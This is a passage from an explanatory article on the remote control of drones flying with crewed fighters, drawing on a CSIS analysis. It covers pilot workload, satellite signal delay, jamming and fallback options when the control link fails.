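Remote control can also create work for the pilot. In another example, a command centre takes drones away from a group of F-35s to protect a valuable aircraft hundreds of miles away. That may be the right decision for the campaign, but the F-35 pilots then have to rebuild their plan and face greater risk. Even when the drones stay, the pilot and a distant controller have to agree over the radio on what the drones should do.

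The CSIS analysis describes hypothetical missions and does not measure workload. It mentions ten F-35s and F-15s flying with 100 drones, a higher ratio of drones to crewed aircraft than any of the usual planning figures, but does not test whether the pilots could manage that many. Its main recommendation is to test this by trying different cockpit controls in stressful exercises.

### Delays and jamming

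When an order goes through a satellite in geostationary orbit, the signal to the drone and the reply take about half a second in total, plus any delay from computers. That would be a serious handicap for steering in a dogfight but hardly matters for an order to patrol an area. With drones that accept goals, communication between people is likely to take longer than the signal. A controller who can't see what the pilot sees may need 20 seconds of explanation before giving the right order.

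Jamming is a bigger danger. With the same transmitter and antennas, a signal from 300 kilometres away arrives with one-hundredth the power of one from 30 kilometres, so an enemy can drown it out more easily. Narrow radio beams and relay aircraft help, but they add equipment that can fail or be attacked. CSIS's imagined war does not show what would happen to remote control if the two sides could no longer support their forces from space, because both still can in that scenario.

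When the link to the remote controller fails, the drones could return home, as Kendall wanted in 2024, but the pilot would lose them mid-battle. They could follow a plan agreed in advance, which works until the situation changes. Or control could pass to the nearest pilot, whose shorter link may still work. That pilot would take over several drones without having followed what they were doing, probably during an attack. To prepare for this, the pilot would have to track the drones throughout the mission, which would use some of the attention the remote controller was supposed to free.
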